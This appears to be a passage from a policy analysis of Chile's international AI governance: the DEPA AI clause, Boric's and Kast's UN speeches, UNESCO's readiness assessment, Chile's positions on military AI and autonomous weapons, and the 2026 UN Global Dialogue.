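Much of the committee's known work has concerned membership and data. It approved the text of the protocol in May 2023 and Costa Rica's terms of entry in May 2025. Working groups have examined applicants individually, starting with South Korea in October 2021, then China and Canada in August 2022. Applicants must show how they will comply with every provision and commit to cooperation or projects with at least some existing members. The cooperation and projects are supposed to produce commercially meaningful results but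 need not involve AI.

The protocol is the main revision of the treaty so far. The parties used it to strengthen the rules on data and digital products, but not the AI clause. AI was already well known by then, as ChatGPT had been out for about six months when the committee approved the text.

It is harder to tell how much the parties have discussed AI regulation under DEPA. In January 2024, Watanabe had no information on regulatory dialogues held under the agreement, and so declined to judge how well it works as a forum.

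### Is the clause too soft to matter?

Watanabe makes the best case against DEPA's AI clause, objecting more to duplication than to weakness. Governments were already discussing AI principles and compatible frameworks at the OECD, in the G7 and in bilateral talks. Another forum requires more coordination and could fragment the discussion further. Watanabe suspects that trade specialists praise the clause partly because they do not know what digital policy officials are doing elsewhere.

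The scholars Watanabe reviews offer several replies. Mira Burri values DEPA as a basis for making different national frameworks work together. Stephanie Honey calls it a "living agreement", in which governments and businesses can work out responses to new technology as it appears, but concedes that the AI provisions still need a lot of detail. Matthew Goodman argues from APEC's record that a soft approach suits Asia. In response, Watanabe makes the good point that it is not obvious what a treaty adds if APEC already does this well without one.

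The case for a soft AI clause is stronger for Chile than for Japan, the country Watanabe is advising. Japan sits in the G7 and has regular digital talks with the EU and the United States. Chile has fewer such channels, and DEPA gives it a standing one with Singapore, which belongs to the small group on AI safety testing that Chile is not part of. A stricter clause would also have been awkward for Chile because its government has changed its position on AI law since signing. The existing clause lets Chile switch from a European model to one closer to Singapore's without renegotiating the agreement.

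The clause would matter more if the parties used it to agree on something practical, such as accepting each other's documentation for AI audits. They would not need to amend the treaty, because it already allows mutual recognition as a form of cooperation and lets the joint committee develop arrangements to implement the treaty. Under a footnote, Chile will treat these arrangements, where applicable, as agreements implementing an existing treaty. The Chilean constitution does not require new approval from Congress for such agreements unless they deal with matters that require a law.

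## What has Chile said about AI at the United Nations?

Chile's presidents brought up AI in three of the four General Assembly debates from 2023 to 2026. Gabriel Boric wanted governments to act together to control technology companies, while José Antonio Kast wants rules that help people build and use AI. Both saw the UN as a place to discuss AI, though their speeches create no legal duties. Chile's most detailed position is on military AI, in a foreign ministry paper that drew much less attention than the speeches.

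### Boric's speeches

In *El Presidente de la República Gabriel Boric Font interviene ante la Asamblea*, Boric (2023) listed technological change as the third of three urgent tasks, after protecting democracy and dealing with the climate crisis. He compared this change to the Industrial Revolution. As an example of harm, he cited a case in a Spanish town where a mother had reported youths for using AI to make nude images of girls in their class.

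Boric said that all countries had a duty to agree on an ethical framework for AI. He said it should bring human rights into research and innovation, protect the freedom and dignity of people and peoples, and take account of sustainable development. He did not propose a treaty, a new institution or a deadline. He also said that Chile could become a reference point for AI in Latin America. His science minister took up that ambition at the Santiago meeting a month later.

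His 2024 speech was more specific. The text on the UN's website is Presidencia de Chile's *Ideas fuerza para la intervención de S.E. en el debate general* (2024). "Ideas fuerza" means key ideas, so Boric may not have read it out word for word, but the United Nations summary of the speech as delivered confirms the main points on AI. He argued that AI systems reproduce prejudices and stereotypes because the data used to train them are biased, and that history shows companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. He wanted the international community to demand three things:

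- traceable algorithms, so that someone can reconstruct how a system reached a result;
- audits of the data that developers use;
- human intervention to correct what goes wrong.

Otherwise, he warned, the world might within a few years see the "digital extermination of non-hegemonic cultures".

Boric's three demands only partly address that warning. A data audit could show that a model's training material contains almost no Mapudungun, the language of Chile's largest indigenous people, but someone would still have to collect texts and train a model on them, as the LatamGPT project has tried to do for the region's Spanish and Portuguese. The demands fit his other complaint, about bias, much better. They also resemble parts of the AI bill he had sent to Congress four months earlier, so he was asking other countries for measures that Chile had not yet passed.

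The posted text also quotes a law of robotics from the novelist Isaac Asimov, that a robot may not harm humanity or, by inaction, let humanity come to harm. The UN summary leaves this out. Boric may have skipped the line when he spoke, or the UN's writers may have thought it unimportant.

*S.E. El Presidente de la República, Gabriel Boric Font, realiza intervención* (Boric, 2025) does not mention AI. Boric spoke mainly about Gaza, Ukraine, political lies, the oceans and his nomination of former president Michelle Bachelet for UN Secretary-General. The omission of AI is a little surprising, because a month earlier the Assembly had created a scientific panel and a global forum on AI, which came closer than anything before them to the multilateral process he had called for in 2023.

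### Kast's "responsible pace"

Kast gave his first speech to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. An official text is hard to find, so press quotations are the best record. La Prensa Austral's *Magallanes, IA y llamados a la inversión* (2026) has the longest quotation on AI.

Kast said that AI was too important to leave to experts because it raises ethical and geopolitical questions. He rejected what he called a false dilemma between innovation and responsibility, much as his science minister had done at home. He said that going faster is not always better, but that Chile would not give up opportunities out of fear. He put the possible gain at 10% or 20% of the Chilean economy. The estimate means little because the quoted passage gives no source or time frame for it.

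He called Chile's approach "ritmo responsable", or responsible pace, by which the country should advance as fast as it can responsibly manage. In practice, this means regulation that enables rather than prohibits, "rigorous evaluation", and investment in talent, computing power and energy.

| | Boric, 2023 and 2024 | Kast, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Bias, inequality and the loss of minority cultures | Missing out through fear, or moving faster than Chile can manage |
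| Regulation | Governments must regulate because companies will not regulate themselves | Rules should enable and not prohibit |
| Checks on AI | Traceable algorithms, data audits, corrective human intervention | Rigorous evaluation |
| Benefits for Chile | Regional leadership | Economic growth |
| The UN's role | Agreeing on an ethical framework | Bringing humanity together to discuss AI |

Despite their different politics, Presidents Boric and Kast both treat AI as an ethical question that governments should discuss together, and both want some form of checking. Boric also said in 2024 that AI could contribute a great deal to the world. The two presidents differ mainly on prohibition and on companies. Boric's bill would have banned some uses of AI outright, and he told the Assembly that self-regulation does not work. Kast ruled out regulation that prohibits, and he did not criticize the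 companies in the quoted passage.

Taken literally, "responsible pace" is quite a cautious rule. Chile has no AI law and no evident body that tests the most advanced models, so its capacity to manage AI is limited. A government that followed the rule strictly would build that capacity before speeding up, but Kast's government seems to want to do both at once. It is also unclear who would do the rigorous evaluation. The substitute bill requires no prior authorisation, so evaluation before release would be largely up to companies unless a sector-specific law requires it.

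Several other leaders at the Assembly went further and called for action to regulate AI because of its effects on global security, according to Kelly (2026) in *Líderes mundiales piden a la ONU regular avance de la IA*.

### AI and the agendas Kast wants to suspend

Kast used the same speech to criticise the UN, which he said had not met the challenges of the time. He proposed that it cut bureaucracy and concentrate its budget where lives are at stake, suspend agendas that are not priorities, and reform the Security Council, which Boric had also wanted. 24 Horas' *Kast en la ONU llama a invertir en Chile* (2026) also reported these proposals. According to El Mostrador's *Kast proclama que “Chile está de vuelta” y hace guiño a Trump* (2026), the criticism was similar to Donald Trump's objections to the organisation.

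Kast does not seem to include AI among the agendas he thinks should be suspended. *Kast ante la ONU* (Barrientos, 2026) quotes him as saying that the UN must be able to sit humanity down to talk about "the technology that is going to decide this century", before an algorithm settles everything. This is a stronger statement of AI's importance than any Boric made at the UN.

The proposals could still affect the UN's work on AI. If the UN limited its budget to places where lives are at stake, it could easily cut a forum for discussing AI governance or studies of bias and indigenous languages, because these do not save lives directly. Kast did not name the agendas he had in mind, at least in the passages the press quoted, so it is hard to know whether he would protect AI ethics as well as high-level talks.

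### UNESCO's recommendation and the readiness assessment

The UN's work on AI ethics has involved Chile more than most countries. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation is non-binding. It derives principles such as accountability, transparency and privacy from human rights, human dignity and environmental sustainability, and lists policies that governments can use to apply those principles.

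The Recommendation overlaps heavily with the OECD principles, but UNESCO takes a clearer position on regulation. Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, wrote in the foreword to UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) that the Recommendation rests on the belief that light-touch regulation is not enough. Of the texts Chile has adopted, the Recommendation probably fits Kast's approach least well.

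UNESCO designed the Readiness Assessment Methodology to show governments how prepared they are to apply the Recommendation. It has three stages: a diagnosis of the country's laws, society, research, economy and infrastructure; a consultation to produce a roadmap; and policy recommendations. Ramos called Chile the "very first country" to complete it. The executive summary makes the weaker but compatible claim that Chile was one of the first to implement it.

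The main findings were mixed, and Chile has since acted on some of them:

| Finding in 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|
| Chile urgently needed to update its laws on personal data and cybersecurity | Chile published a new cybersecurity law in April 2024 and a new personal data law that December |
| No rules on how government should buy AI systems, or on redress for harm from AI | Still no general AI law |
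| Public spending on research and development was only 0.34% of GDP in 2020, low for the OECD | A regional index in 2026 still found wide gaps with Europe and Asia |
| No specific policy on AI's environmental effects, or on using it to preserve heritage and indigenous languages | The 2024 update of the national AI policy added strands on the environment and culture |
| Good internet access, but data centres and computing power lagged behind | Kast has promised investment in computing and energy |

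UNESCO also found large gender gaps in science and technology, and gaps in inclusion between cities and the countryside.

UNESCO's recommendations partly support each side of the Chilean debate. It advised Chile to set up governance that can adapt as AI changes, and to use government purchasing to promote ethical principles. It also recommended non-binding guidelines and trying sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision. Ramos argued that responsible regulation is consistent with innovation and growth, which is close to Kast's point about the false dilemma. Unlike Kast, Ramos concluded that governments need to regulate more.

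The assessment is useful evidence of where Chile stood in 2023, but it is not an independent audit, because Chile's science ministry co-operated closely, organising workshops and gathering information. Ramos also praised Chile for helping to establish a regional AI council, although governments in the region had only just proposed the council and do not seem to have set it up.

### Military AI

In December 2024 the General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Chile's Ministerio de Relaciones Exteriores replied in 2025 with *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*. The ministry wrote it under Boric, and Kast's government is free to change the position.

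The ministry saw real benefits in military AI, including better analysis and logistics, stronger cyberdefence, and help with planning peacekeeping missions and checking that countries comply with arms control agreements. It also took positions on the risks:

- International law applies, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law.
- Humans must keep control of every action critical to informing and carrying out decisions on using nuclear weapons.
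- Countries need safeguards to stop irresponsible actors from acquiring and misusing military AI, but these should not block fair access to civilian AI.
- Governments should prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, whether to states or to terrorist groups.
- Governments should build confidence by exchanging information, good practices and lessons learned.
- Developing countries need training and other support so that they can take a full part in the talks.

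The demand for human control over nuclear weapons covers the analysis of attack warnings as well as the final order to launch. People would have to stay involved when an AI system analyses warnings, because its analysis informs the decision. Chile gives up nothing by asking for this, since it has no nuclear weapons.

The safeguards are harder to put into practice. The same general-purpose model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and a control on who may use it would affect both. As an importer of AI, Chile would mostly be subject to such controls, which may explain why the ministry insisted on access. The ministry did not say how to separate civilian and military uses.

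The ministry thought it important for countries to be able to develop national strategies, rules and laws on military AI. It described Chile's civilian AI policy at some length but did not mention any Chilean policy on how the armed forces may use AI.

Much of the position comes from REAIM, a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Chile took part in the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and endorsed their non-binding documents, the "Call to Action" and the "Blueprint for Action". The passage on nuclear weapons closely follows the Blueprint's wording. It is unclear whether Chile endorsed the text of the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026.

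Chile's and Costa Rica's foreign ministries also held a regional workshop on responsible military AI in Chile on 13 and 14 June 2024, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. Thirteen countries from Latin America and the Caribbean took part, including Argentina, Brazil and Mexico. Chile sent people from its defence ministry and armed forces as well as diplomats. Nine of the thirteen countries neither attended the Bletchley or Seoul AI safety summits nor signed the Paris statement.

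### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, fell outside the main scope of that request. The ministry mentioned them only once, to say Chile wants a common understanding of how countries develop and use them.

Chile went further in 2018, when it joined Austria and Brazil in a working paper proposing that members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons negotiate a legally binding instrument to keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Chile's wording in 2025 was softer, but the Assembly had asked mainly about other things, so the difference does not show that Chile had changed its mind.

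On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on these weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They gave experts two years to draw up a text but did not decide whether it would be binding, the central point of the proposal Chile had backed eight years earlier. No Chilean statement on the decision is readily available, so it is unclear whether Kast's government still wants a treaty.

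### Resolutions and the Global Dialogue

Voting records show little about Chile's views on civilian AI. The General Assembly adopted its first two AI resolutions in 2024, one proposed by the United States and the other by China. Another resolution, in August 2025, created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly adopted all three without a vote. Countries can still show support by co-sponsoring a resolution, but it is unclear which of these Chile co-sponsored.

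The December 2024 resolution on military AI went to a vote. Chile very probably voted in favour, since the Netherlands and South Korea, which proposed the resolution, had also sponsored the workshop in Chile.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Recurring themes included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. Some of the discussion was similar to Kast's later speech. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, for example, said that his country wanted to use AI wisely and did not need to be first, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*.

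Chile's science minister attended, and the programme in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* included time for statements by heads of delegation. No Chilean statement is readily available, though the minister may have spoken without the text appearing online.

Chile was represented indirectly through the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that it helped found in 1964 and stayed in after joining the OECD. Uruguay read the statement of the Group of 77 (2026) and China, which made four requests:

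1. Make capacity-building a permanent part of international co-operation on AI, extending to institutions, universities and regulators as well as training courses.
2. Put voluntary funding arrangements for this into practice.
3. Use the Dialogue to set up partnerships and technical co-operation, as well as to exchange views.
4. Make the scientific panel, the Dialogue and the rest of the UN work together, so that evidence informs policy and policy leads to practical support.

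The group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for respect for each country's "policy space", meaning its freedom to choose its own rules. Either Chilean president could accept that, since Boric's government had made similar complaints about unequal access in the Santiago Declaration and Kast wants investment in talent and computing. But the group has more than 130 members with very different views on regulation, so its statement is weak evidence of what Chile wants. Chile will have another chance to speak for itself at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.
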